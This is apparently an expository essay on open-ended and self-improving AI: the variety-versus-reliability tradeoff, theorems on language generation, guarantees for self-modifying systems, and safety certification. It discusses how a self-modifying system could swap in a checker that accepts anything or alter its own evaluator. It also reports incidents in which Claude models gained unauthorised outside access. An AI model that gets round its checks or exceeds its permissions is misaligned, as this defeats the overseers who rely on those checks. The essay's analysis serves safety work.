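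Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request instead, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this change was not statistically significant. They did not test whether the rewordings lowered quality.

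Jiang and colleagues think changes to training are a crucial part of the remedy, because prompts and sampling settings put the burden on users. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can reword prompts for users. They add that the failure of the sampling method min-p is weak evidence against remedies that leave training unchanged. Their reason is that *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, collected human ratings that show no advantage for it in variety or quality when reanalysed.

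### Whether a generator can be both valid and complete

These experiments can't show whether the conflict is unavoidable. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a version of it as a game, in which a language is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the generator must produce a string of its own. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate, but it never learns which candidate is correct or whether its own outputs were valid.

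Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one method works for every such list. After a finite number of steps, everything it produces is valid and has not yet appeared. The number of steps depends on the language and the order in which the adversary presents examples, and the generator may never detect that it has made its last mistake. If the list of candidates is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance is always enough.

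Validity can be easy to achieve if coverage doesn't matter. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that produces only powers of 10 when the true language is the positive integers. Its output is always valid, but 10, 100, 1,000 and so on include only six of the first million integers.

A simplified version of an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan shows why full coverage is harder. Suppose one candidate is "all integers", and the others are "all integers from −1 upwards", "all integers from −2 upwards" and so on. A generator that always produces an unseen positive integer is valid from the start, whichever language is true. But suppose the set of strings it could produce must eventually match the unseen part of the true language exactly. The adversary can then defeat it as follows:

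1. Reveal integers from −1 upwards until the generator's possible outputs match that language, which means they exclude −2.
2. Reveal −2, and continue with integers from −2 upwards until the possible outputs exclude −3.
3. Carry on in the same way forever.

The adversary eventually reveals every integer, so the true language is "all integers", and the generator has excluded a valid number infinitely many times. If the generator fails to narrow its outputs at some stage, the adversary can stay with the current language, which the generator will never match.

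Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a much more general result about lists of candidates for which no method can always identify the true language from examples. Most interesting lists are of this kind. For such a list, no generator that writes one token at a time, such as a language model, can reliably become both valid and complete, however many examples it sees. The result also holds when the examples are random draws from the true language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the analysis to generators of every type.

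Ordinary sampling fails on validity because softmax gives every token some probability, including erroneous ones. Top-p and min-p can improve validity by reducing coverage. The theorem implies that no sampling rule can entirely remove the conflict between validity and coverage for these lists.

A generator can, however, guarantee partial coverage while eventually producing only valid strings. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) order strings by importance and measure what fraction of the first *N* strings of the true language the generator produces as *N* grows. Their method guarantees at least 1/8 in the long run. They later raised this to 1/2 in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), which is the best possible guarantee for a deterministic generator. Even a generator that knew the true language could not guarantee more,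 because the adversary can always take the most important remaining string. The limit therefore comes from competition with the adversary and does not indicate narrow output. Cai and colleagues show that a randomized generator can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the adversary must decide in advance the order in which it takes strings.

How much variety a model gains when some errors are allowed depends on the task. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) finds that if important strings must appear promptly, broad coverage requires some invalid output, though the errors can be made rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some lists of candidates, accepting more errors does not increase coverage.

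All these results concern the long run, so we can't use them to predict the error rate of any existing model. The impossibility result also assumes that the generator sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the generator also sees examples marked as invalid, it can achieve both validity and full coverage for every list of candidates that can be numbered. In the integer game, the generator could then keep −2 among its possible outputs until the adversary declared it invalid, and the adversary could not take that declaration back.

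### Better models and checked outputs

Raising the temperature of a fixed model increases variety but reduces reliability, whereas a better model can have more of both. Suppose training lowers the error token's score in the three-token example from 0 to −3 and leaves the good tokens' scores unchanged. At temperature 1, the chance of generating 20 tokens without an error rises from 49% to 96%, while the odds between the two good tokens stay at 73 to 27. The old model could reach 96% only at temperature 0.5, where those odds were 88 to 12. At temperature 2, the new model still has a 54% chance of avoiding errors over 20 tokens, so it is both more varied and more reliable than the old model at temperature 1.

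The new model still becomes less reliable as its temperature rises. A tradeoff within one model is therefore poor evidence that future models must give up variety to become reliable. According to Zhang and colleagues, training can also avoid some of the loss of variety, since their formula preserves the odds between equally good answers if α is zero.

If someone can check outputs before using them, more variety requires more computing time but doesn't have to reduce reliability. With a perfect checker, the old model would need about two attempts per valid text at temperature 1 and about 13 at temperature 2. Every accepted text would be valid at either temperature, and those accepted at temperature 2 would be more varied. Searching for a proof that Lean can check works roughly this way.

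An imperfect checker changes the result. Suppose it accepts every valid text and 1% of faulty ones. About 0.04% of the accepted texts would be faulty at temperature 0.5, but about 11% would be at temperature 2, because the model would produce many more faulty texts for each valid one. High temperatures therefore need better checkers, and there may be no good checker for jokes or research ideas.

### When users want to be surprised

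Users welcome some departures from their requests. *Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI* (Hauhio, 2024) considers people who want a tool both to follow their instructions and to surprise them. It proposes measuring the share of outputs that meet the user's goal, the share that the user finds valuable, and the share that satisfy both criteria.

Suppose a user generates 20 images, of which 12 (60%) match the request, 10 (50%) are valuable and 8 (40%) are both. The other two valuable images are surprises, and the user may change the goal because of them, which Hauhio counts as a form of Boden's transformational creativity. He calls a tool "aptly uncontrollable" if the user can partly guide it but it sometimes leads to unplanned results. His argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but it shows that a single error rate can't describe a creative tool,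 because testing only whether images match the request would count the two valuable surprises as failures.

### When a model learns from its own output

Repetitive outputs don't change a fixed model's probabilities, so the next user can still raise the temperature or reword the prompt to get more variety. But if a system builds on its own outputs, whatever is missing from one round may also be missing from the next.

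Suppose developers sample from the three-token model at temperature 0.5, train a new model to copy those probabilities exactly, and repeat the process. The odds between the two good tokens start at 2.7 to 1 and grow to 7.4 to 1 after one round, 55 to 1 after two, and about 3,000 to 1 after three. Errors also become extremely rare, so a test of reliability alone would show steady improvement while the second good token was disappearing. Using temperature 2 in every round would instead raise the error's probability from 3.5% to about 27% after three rounds.

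Sampling at temperature 1 would preserve the probabilities on average, but rare options could still vanish by chance. An option with a one-in-a-thousand probability has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand samples, and if it doesn't appear, a model that copied those samples exactly would never produce it.

Real training is more complicated, but there is evidence that variety matters to it. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then trained smaller models on the questions with worked solutions. Training on questions from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average score on three mathematics tests from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on questions from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%. This was a single round in which one model taught another, so it doesn't show how the effect would build up over repeated rounds.

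*PRISM* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Once a model's attempts become variants of the same solution, the rewards provide little new information and improvement stalls. *PRISM* trains models so that users can steer them towards different kinds of answer. This preserved variety during later training on mathematics and code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps some variety outside the language model, even if the newest agents have become alike.

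## Limits and guarantees that hold without a forecast

A system that keeps learning from its own output may come to behave very differently from anything its designers tested. Some statements about it will still be true, because they follow from its resources or from the rules for changing it.

### Limits on time, memory, energy and description length

A time limit excludes any task that provably takes longer. To sort a million items by comparing two at a time, a program must distinguish every possible order, and in the worst case each comparison rules out at most half of the remaining orders. Some lists therefore need at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, comparisons. However inventive an open-ended system is, it cannot produce a program that sorts every such list this way in only ten million comparisons.

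Energy also sets limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A computer that tried every 256-bit encryption key, erasing a single bit for each, would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is more than a trillion times what the Sun will give off in its lifetime. This rules out searching this way, but a mathematical shortcut might find the key without trying most of the others. The sorting limit is stronger because it covers every method that sorts by comparing items.

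Limited memory can prevent a machine from learning, as well as force it to repeat itself. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that at least one classification problem is learnable from examples by an ordinary computer but not by a machine with a fixed, finite memory.

A closed, deterministic program cannot output much more information than it and its data contain, if information is measured by the length of the shortest description. Suppose the program and its data take up 100,000 bits, and it runs for fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Anything it prints can then be described in about 100,100 bits by giving the program, its data and the step number. Almost no file of a million random bits has a description that short, so the program will almost certainly never print a particular one. By similar counting, a system that may answer only 20 yes-or-no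 questions can reveal at most 20 bits of a secret.

These limits offer little protection against harm that needs few resources. A command that deletes a company's records may be under 20 characters long and take less than a second to run.

### How much an agent needs to know

Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness by the information an agent needs. They study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action, on chance, and on unknown facts about the environment, θ. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about θ that would let an agent earn it:

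*B*(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; *X*) among all ways of choosing an action *X* with an expected reward of at least ρ.

The mutual information I(θ; *X*) measures how much the choice of action depends on θ. Suppose a safe has eight equally likely combinations, and an agent earns 1 for entering the right one and 0 otherwise. A blind guess earns 1/8 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 1/8 is zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent must know the combination, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

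Under this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first *T* steps, grows at least in proportion to *T*. This can't happen if the set of actions, *A*, is finite. The proof takes one line:

I(θ; *X*) ≤ H(*X*) ≤ log |*A*|.

H(*X*), the entropy of the action, is the information needed to specify it. An action can't carry more information about θ than that, and the entropy is highest when all |*A*| actions are equally likely. For example, if the actions are texts of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, the bit-equivalent can't exceed about 4,907 bits. Anyone can calculate this ceiling before running the agent. However, it limits only the information useful for earning rewards, and a single text might still be very valuable or do great damage.

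Having infinitely many actions isn't enough for open-endedness either. If there are infinitely many levers whose average payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent is at most log *T* after *T* steps, or about 20 bits after a million. Untried levers all look alike, so the only useful thing the agent can learn is which of the levers it has tried is best. It may also learn a lot that barely helps it. For example, if a lever always pays the same amount, which could be any number between 0 and 1, one pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, but hardly any of them help the agent earn more.

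Zhu and Van Roy prove that an environment they call the insatiable linear bandit is open-ended. It has infinitely many switches, each with an unknown value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. At each step, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and earns the sum of their values, plus some noise. A switch chosen at random loses 1 on average, but about 16% of switches have positive values. An agent that knew the first *m* values could turn on only those switches with positive values and earn about 0.083*m* on average, so it can always earn more by learning about more switches.

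An agent that only ever considers the first *M* switches has only 2^*M* actions, which caps its bit-equivalent at *M* bits. Thompson sampling, a standard method, also fails. It draws a plausible value for every switch and acts as if those values were correct, but infinitely many switches look good in any draw. The method works if the agent starts with only some of the switches and gradually considers more.

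A variant of this environment remains open-ended even though every reward is 0 or 1. A system can therefore keep learning useful things when its score is capped, which matters to an overseer who sees only the score. The definition covers only bandit problems, in which actions have no lasting effects, so it doesn't yet apply to systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Whether anyone could have known AdA's ceiling

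The novelty of AdA, the agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world, levelled off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to limits on the richness of its tasks and the size of its neural network. AdA's developers knew the basic figures for both in advance. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes a pool of 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, which combine to make 25 billion tasks. The single-player agent had 353 million parameters.

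A fixed network and a finite pool of tasks could not have produced novelty forever. But if each parameter takes 32 bits, the network has about 2 to the power of 11 billion possible settings, which is too many for this limit to help estimate when novelty would end.

AdA did not run out of tasks. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps, and each attempt at a task took at least 75 steps, so it could have trained on at most about 1.3 billion tasks, or 5% of the pool. Many of the remaining tasks were probably too similar to those it had already seen.

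Smaller experiments were more informative. Agents with access to all 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents limited to 200 million, especially with larger networks. The team also found that too simple a world can limit the benefit of a larger network. Someone with these results could have forecast that a richer world would delay the plateau, but not derived the figure of one month. A specific weakness was easier to foresee from the tasks themselves. AdA failed a test that people could solve, in which one object had to be used as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in its world.

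Systems that improve only the harness, the program around a frozen language model, may have a similar ceiling. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that no change to the harness can take an agent past the limits of its model. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, makes the narrower point that a rule for accepting changes can only select among behaviours the model already produces. On 52 SWE-bench tasks, the choice of model affected the score most. Sengupta's additions raised the number of tasks solved from 24 to 28 for one model and from 29 to 34 for another, in single runs.

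This is hard to use as a bound because nobody knows a model's limits until someone has found a good harness for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine used the same model throughout, yet its best agent did far better than its first.

### Properties that every change preserves

Designers may care less about how capable a system becomes than about whether it keeps some property *P*, such as never writing to files outside its own folder. Suppose a self-modifying program replaces itself only after a checker has proved that the new version will preserve *P*. If version 0 has *P*, then by induction every later version has it too, however many there are, so *P* is an invariant. However, *P* must include that the program keeps using a reliable checker. Otherwise version 5 could stay inside its folder but install a checker that accepts anything, and version 6 might then write outside the folder.

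This guarantee limits creativity, because the checker must also reject some harmless changes. Suppose it always gives an answer and never accepts a program that lacks *P*. If it also accepted every program that has *P*, it would correctly determine whether any program has *P*. Rice's theorem, which limits what algorithms can determine about programs' behaviour, rules this out. The checker must in fact reject infinitely many harmless changes, because designers could correct a finite number of mistakes with a list of exceptions.

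The theorem doesn't measure the value of the rejected changes, and designers can avoid much of the loss for some properties. They could run every version inside a fixed layer of software that blocks attempts to write outside the folder. Every version would then have *P*, whatever its code, and the layer would not change how a harmless version behaves. The checker would still reject harmless programs that lack the layer, but designers could add it to them. This works because the layer can detect a forbidden action as it happens. It would not work for a property such as never misleading a reader.

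Engineers often use cruder restrictions. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that can edit only approved parts of itself, and its designers say these limits can rule out useful but more invasive changes.

### Proving that a change is useful

The self-rewriting machine in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) needs a proof that a change will help, rather than a proof that the change preserves some property. It starts with axioms about its hardware, initial code and environment, and a utility function that measures success. It rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code has a higher expected utility than continuing to search for alternatives. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding something better later, so Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted change is the best choice, given the axioms. The machine may also replace the part of itself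 that searches for proofs.

The utility function is the only part of this design that addresses safety. If it contains no penalty for hurting people, a rewrite that hurts people may be provably useful.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He responds to Rice's theorem by arguing that it concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events. He also thinks some useful proofs may be easy. For instance, the machine might prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time the change takes, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of leaving the subroutine as it is.

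He adds that if no proof exists that a change is useful, people can't do much either. The Darwin Gödel Machine counts against this because it succeeded using tests instead of proofs. But *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that changes accepted for their scores can suit the test tasks but not others (overfitting), or make an agent lose abilities it had before.

### Statistical guarantees

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. Testing each change separately does not achieve this. If every test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless change, and the errors are independent, a system that tries 100 useless changes has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues set an error budget, δ, for the whole run. One way to divide it is to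 allow attempt *k* an error rate of

α_*k* = δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

These rates never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, so later changes need stronger evidence. Suppose a change raises the success rate by two percentage points, and the designers want a 90% chance of accepting it. About 59,000 comparisons with the current version are enough on the first attempt, and about 92,000 on the tenth, according to one of Wu and colleagues' formulas.

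In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When it accepted any change that did well on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the runs needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at the 5% level worked just as well with fewer evaluations.

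In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with such an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%, almost entirely by rejecting changes that made no difference. The system also accepted fewer real improvements, so its final performance was lower. Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. It accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected a second change whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared in 25,000 new comparisons.

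A statistical guarantee can also create a ceiling. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a rule that compares gains on tasks the agent was failing with possible losses on tasks it was getting right. Let *Z* be the agent's failure rate, *d* the largest average change in reward that the rule allows on tasks it was getting right, and ε the total allowance for measurement error. If the measurements are within their stated errors, the rule can't approve any further improvement once the agent's expected reward reaches

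1 − (1 − *Z*)*d* − ε.

Suppose each task earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, *d* is 5% and ε is 3%. The rule then stops approving changes when the agent succeeds on about 92% of tasks, even if a better version is available. Cai and colleagues also give a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can exceed this limit. However, they show that the amount of evaluation needed to confirm a gain can grow as the gains shrink.

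Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves general guarantees of learning if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the rules the system could reach. A system that can keep adding more flexible rules may eventually fit any finite set of examples, including their errors, without learning anything that applies to new cases. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to safety and concludes that without such a limit, an agent may stop generalising correctly from a finite number of corrections.

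Wang and colleagues' rule requires every new version to stay below a capacity limit and to beat the old one by a set margin on separate data. Because each accepted change must improve the system by a minimum amount, the rule also limits the number of changes, with high probability. If the error rate starts at 30%, the lowest possible rate under the capacity limit is 10%, and each accepted change lowers it by at least two points, the system can accept at most ten changes. Calculating this limit doesn't require predicting any of the changes.

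### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee depends on assumptions about the system and its surroundings. The induction argument depends on the computer running the program as written, and Schmidhuber's proofs depend on his axioms being true. Wu and colleagues assume that the system can't alter its evaluator, and their guarantee doesn't limit how much harm a wrongly accepted change could do. Wang and colleagues point out that if a system can modify the rule for accepting changes, that rule needs protection too, and so does whatever protects it. They don't claim to have solved this regress.

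Sengupta explains why self-modification makes such assumptions especially fragile. Most guarantees about learning assume that the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner, but a self-modifying agent may produce both. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline tests to the internet and Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

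Supporters of provable safety can reply that a proof's assumptions are at least written down. Engineers can check each one, monitor it while the system runs, and shut the system down if an assumption fails. Tests also rely on assumptions, mainly that future conditions will resemble the test, but these are harder to list. A true theorem also has no exceptions for a cleverer system to find. Proofs are becoming easier to produce as well, because an untrusted AI can write one and a much simpler program, such as Lean's proof checker, can verify it.

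Critics can answer that the Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, whereas "harmless" doesn't. A checker might prove that a program writes only to its own folder, but the file could contain the design of a dangerous molecule. Proving the file safe would require an exact model of how molecules affect the human body, which nobody has. A cleverer system may also be better at finding places where the model is wrong. Engineers can check only the assumptions they have thought of, and even the fairly simple evolutionary algorithm at the University of Sussex made use of a nearby monitor that its designers had not considered.

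The critics' argument seems decisive against any general promise that a system will do no harm. It is much weaker against promises about memory, file access or permissions, because these depend mostly on machines that engineers built and can inspect.

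## Can open-ended discovery meet the safety standards for high-stakes uses?

Safety engineers usually ask whether a system is safe enough for one stated use, not whether it will never do harm. An open-ended system could meet that standard, but most established methods of showing that a system is safe enough assume it won't change.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an infusion pump that delivers a painkiller into a patient's vein, the manufacturer first defines the use, such as treating adults on a hospital ward with a nurse on call. Engineers then list the hazards, including overdoses, underdoses and air in the line, and gather evidence about each one. The assurance case connects the evidence to the hazards. It might argue that an overdose is acceptably unlikely because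 a valve limits the flow whatever the software does, citing tests of the valve. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) explains that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so developers have to state exactly what they are claiming.

Civil aviation has one of the strictest regimes. Regulators expect fewer than one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system in a billion hours of operation. That may sound excessive, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that even this rate implies about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. For the software, developers follow a standard called DO-178, whose checks build on a wider safety analysis of the aircraft:

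| Step | What engineers do | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Write down what the software should do | Its functions |
| Hazard analysis | Work out what happens if each function fails | Its functions and surroundings |
| Verification | Check the code against the requirements | The code |
| Version control | Record which version flies, and repeat the affected checks after any change | The version, between checks |

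Software that kept inventing new functions in flight would undermine every step in the table. Only the target for acceptable risk would still apply.

DO-178 doesn't require developers to estimate how often their software will fail, because its drafters found no method they trusted enough. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate and then accepted evidence that could not establish it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

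### A billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours, they would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies running at once about 342 years.

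Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in the early 1990s, reaches a similar conclusion for a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this target would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

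Littlewood and Strigini get much the same answer by a different method. If engineers have no prior knowledge of a system and it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Engineers could justify more confidence only if they had good reasons for it before the test began.

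Testing is less of an obstacle for software that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. Many targets are also less strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which nuclear engineers should never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that software meets this figure takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible in simulation.

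In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had set one numerical limit for all software. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether the simulator was accurate and could detect a wrong answer.

### Why a changing system loses credit

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the failure rate is the same in every trial. When engineers change a program, even to correct a fault, they may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers can apparently be confident in a correction only after running the new version for a long time without seeing a failure that it caused.

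Suppose a thousand infusion pumps run continuously for ten years without a failure. If their software never changes, they accumulate about 88 million hours, enough to show that failures occur less than once in 29 million hours. If the software changes every day, each version runs for only 24,000 hours in total, enough to show only that the current version fails less than once in 8,000 hours, however long the pumps have been in service.

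Engineers would reasonably object that the earlier versions must count for something. They do, if the new version comes from the same process and resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this case. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other knowledge, the probability that the next attempt will succeed is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 100 good versions, there is still about a 1% chance that the next one will be bad. This is far too high for an aircraft, and it may be optimistic for an open-ended system, because people generally expect more surprises from more novel designs. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Proofs avoid this problem where they are available, since a proof that every change preserves an invariant also covers versions that nobody has tested.

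### When a safety certificate expires

Sheth and colleagues express the problem as a condition on estimated harm. Let *R*ₜ(*T*) be the harm that an observer with the knowledge available at time *t* expects from the artifact produced at time *T*, and let ε be the most that regulators will accept. A certificate issued at time *t* fails if

*R*ₜ(*T*) ≤ ε for some later *T*, but *R*ₜ(*T*\*) > ε for some *T*\* after *T*.

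For example, suppose the pump's manufacturer releases a new version every month and the limit on expected harm is 1.0 on some scale. The expected harm is 0.4 for next month's version and rises by 0.1 with each later version. The first seven versions are acceptable and the eighth is not, so a certificate should last for seven months.

This condition leaves out the most worrying case, in which every later version looks acceptable at time *t* but one of them turns out not to be. The case it does cover is less dangerous because both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so a careful certifier could work out the expiry date and state it on the certificate. Sheth and colleagues' advice to keep evaluating the system addresses the more worrying case better than their formula does.

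Limiting the harm from each artifact also doesn't limit the total harm. If a system releases 10,000 artifacts that each cause 0.001 deaths on average, every one could pass a limit of 0.001, but together they would cause about ten deaths. A certificate for a system that never stops producing artifacts must therefore also limit total harm.

### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve some changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides into three parts:

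- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps this structure. The 2024 edition recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. A plan might let the pump's manufacturer retrain the software on new patients' data or set it to accept readings from another brand of heart monitor. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can ask a court to stop sales.

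The guidance also covers software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on these updates. Healthcare Dive reported that by November 2024 the agency had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI device. FDA (2026) has since asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

An open-ended system would fit such a plan only if its discoveries stayed within the listed changes. For instance, it could look for better ways to retrain the pump's software. But if it discovered that the pump could also treat a different condition, the manufacturer would need a new authorisation.

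The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before the sale, and must do so again after any "substantial modification". Changes to the system or its performance aren't substantial if the provider planned them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

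The European rule may leave more room for discovery than the American one, because an unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor purpose doesn't require a new assessment. But someone has to establish that it affects neither, which could be difficult if the system changes every hour. A provider might try to cover every possible change with a general description, such as "any update that keeps dosing errors below 1%". It is unclear whether assessors would accept this as specifying the changes in advance. This won't be tested soon, because a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

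### Searching freely and releasing frozen artifacts

Developers can avoid many of these difficulties by letting a system search freely but releasing only artifacts that no longer change. Drug regulation already works this way. Regulators examine trials of a molecule rather than certifying the chemist or software that suggested it, and the molecule stays the same however it was discovered.

Open-ended discovery is best suited to high-stakes uses when results are much easier to check than to discover, as with the AI-written proofs that Lean has verified. Algorithms can also be tested after they are discovered. For example, FunSearch, a system that evolves programs with a language model, found a new rule for packing items into as few containers as possible. Sheth and colleagues put the search at about a million iterations. Nobody needed to predict any of them, because a user can run the finished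 rule and check that the items fit.

A large search can still get faulty candidates past a weak test, because some will pass by luck, just as some useless self-modifications do. For example, a candidate with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. Developers can reduce this risk by running more trials, and the number needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. To keep the chance of accepting any of 100 such candidates at 5%, they need about 760 trials per candidate, and for a million candidates they need about 1,700. However, the system must not learn from the trials, or it may overfit to them.

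The main weakness is that many artifacts cannot be checked reliably. A proposed change to a country's tax system, for example, could do well in every simulation and still have bad effects ten years later. Freezing the artifact also does not prevent harm during the search. A system that searches by running code on a computer with internet access can do damage before anyone decides what to release.

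### Allowing change within an approved envelope

Some uses need a system that adapts while it works. For example, a painkiller pump could learn how each patient responds to the drug, while a valve that never adapts limits the dose. Engineers would then focus most of their safety evidence on the valve. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping such safety monitors simple and as independent as possible from the main controls.

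Suppose the software orders an excessive dose once in 1,000 hours, and the valve fails to stop one in every 10,000 of those orders. An overdose then occurs about once in ten million hours, although neither part alone is nearly that reliable. But if an update makes the software order an excessive dose every hour, overdoses occur about once in 10,000 hours. The envelope therefore also needs to limit how often the software relies on the valve, for instance by switching the pump to a fixed dose after three excessive orders.

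The calculation also assumes that the valve is no more likely to fail when the software does. This is reasonable for a mechanical valve, but less so for a second program. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, separately written programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them.

Sheth and colleagues suggest two kinds of envelope for open-ended systems. One keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. The other limits how much each artifact may differ from the last, so that overseers can keep up. This limit also needs a fixed reference point, because small changes add up. If each version may raise the maximum dose by 1%, the hundredth version could allow 2.7 times the original.

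An FDA rule partly prevents this sort of drift. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change plan, FDA guidance requires them to compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. A changed version can become the reference only after it has been reviewed itself.

A safety envelope protects only against the hazards its designers listed. For example, a valve that limits the dose of a painkiller prevents overdoses, but the software could still give too little and leave a patient in pain. Tightening the envelope to prevent that would leave the system less room to discover a better treatment.

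### Relying on monitoring and rapid correction

Hughes and colleagues suggest a different approach for problems that nobody can foresee. They argue that if new kinds of failure are inevitable, people should build systems that adapt to each failure and become safer as a result. This would require good monitoring and a quick, coordinated response. They present this approach alongside other safety research, such as making AI systems easier to understand and guide, and not as a complete method.

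Unlike the other approaches, monitoring can catch hazards that nobody listed. It works well when failures are frequent, visible and reversible. If a thousand pumps each fail once in 10,000 hours, hospital staff will see two or three failures a day and can soon restore the previous version. If each pump fails once in 100 million hours, the first failure will take more than eleven years to appear, on average, and if it is a fatal overdose, staff can correct the system only after a patient has died.

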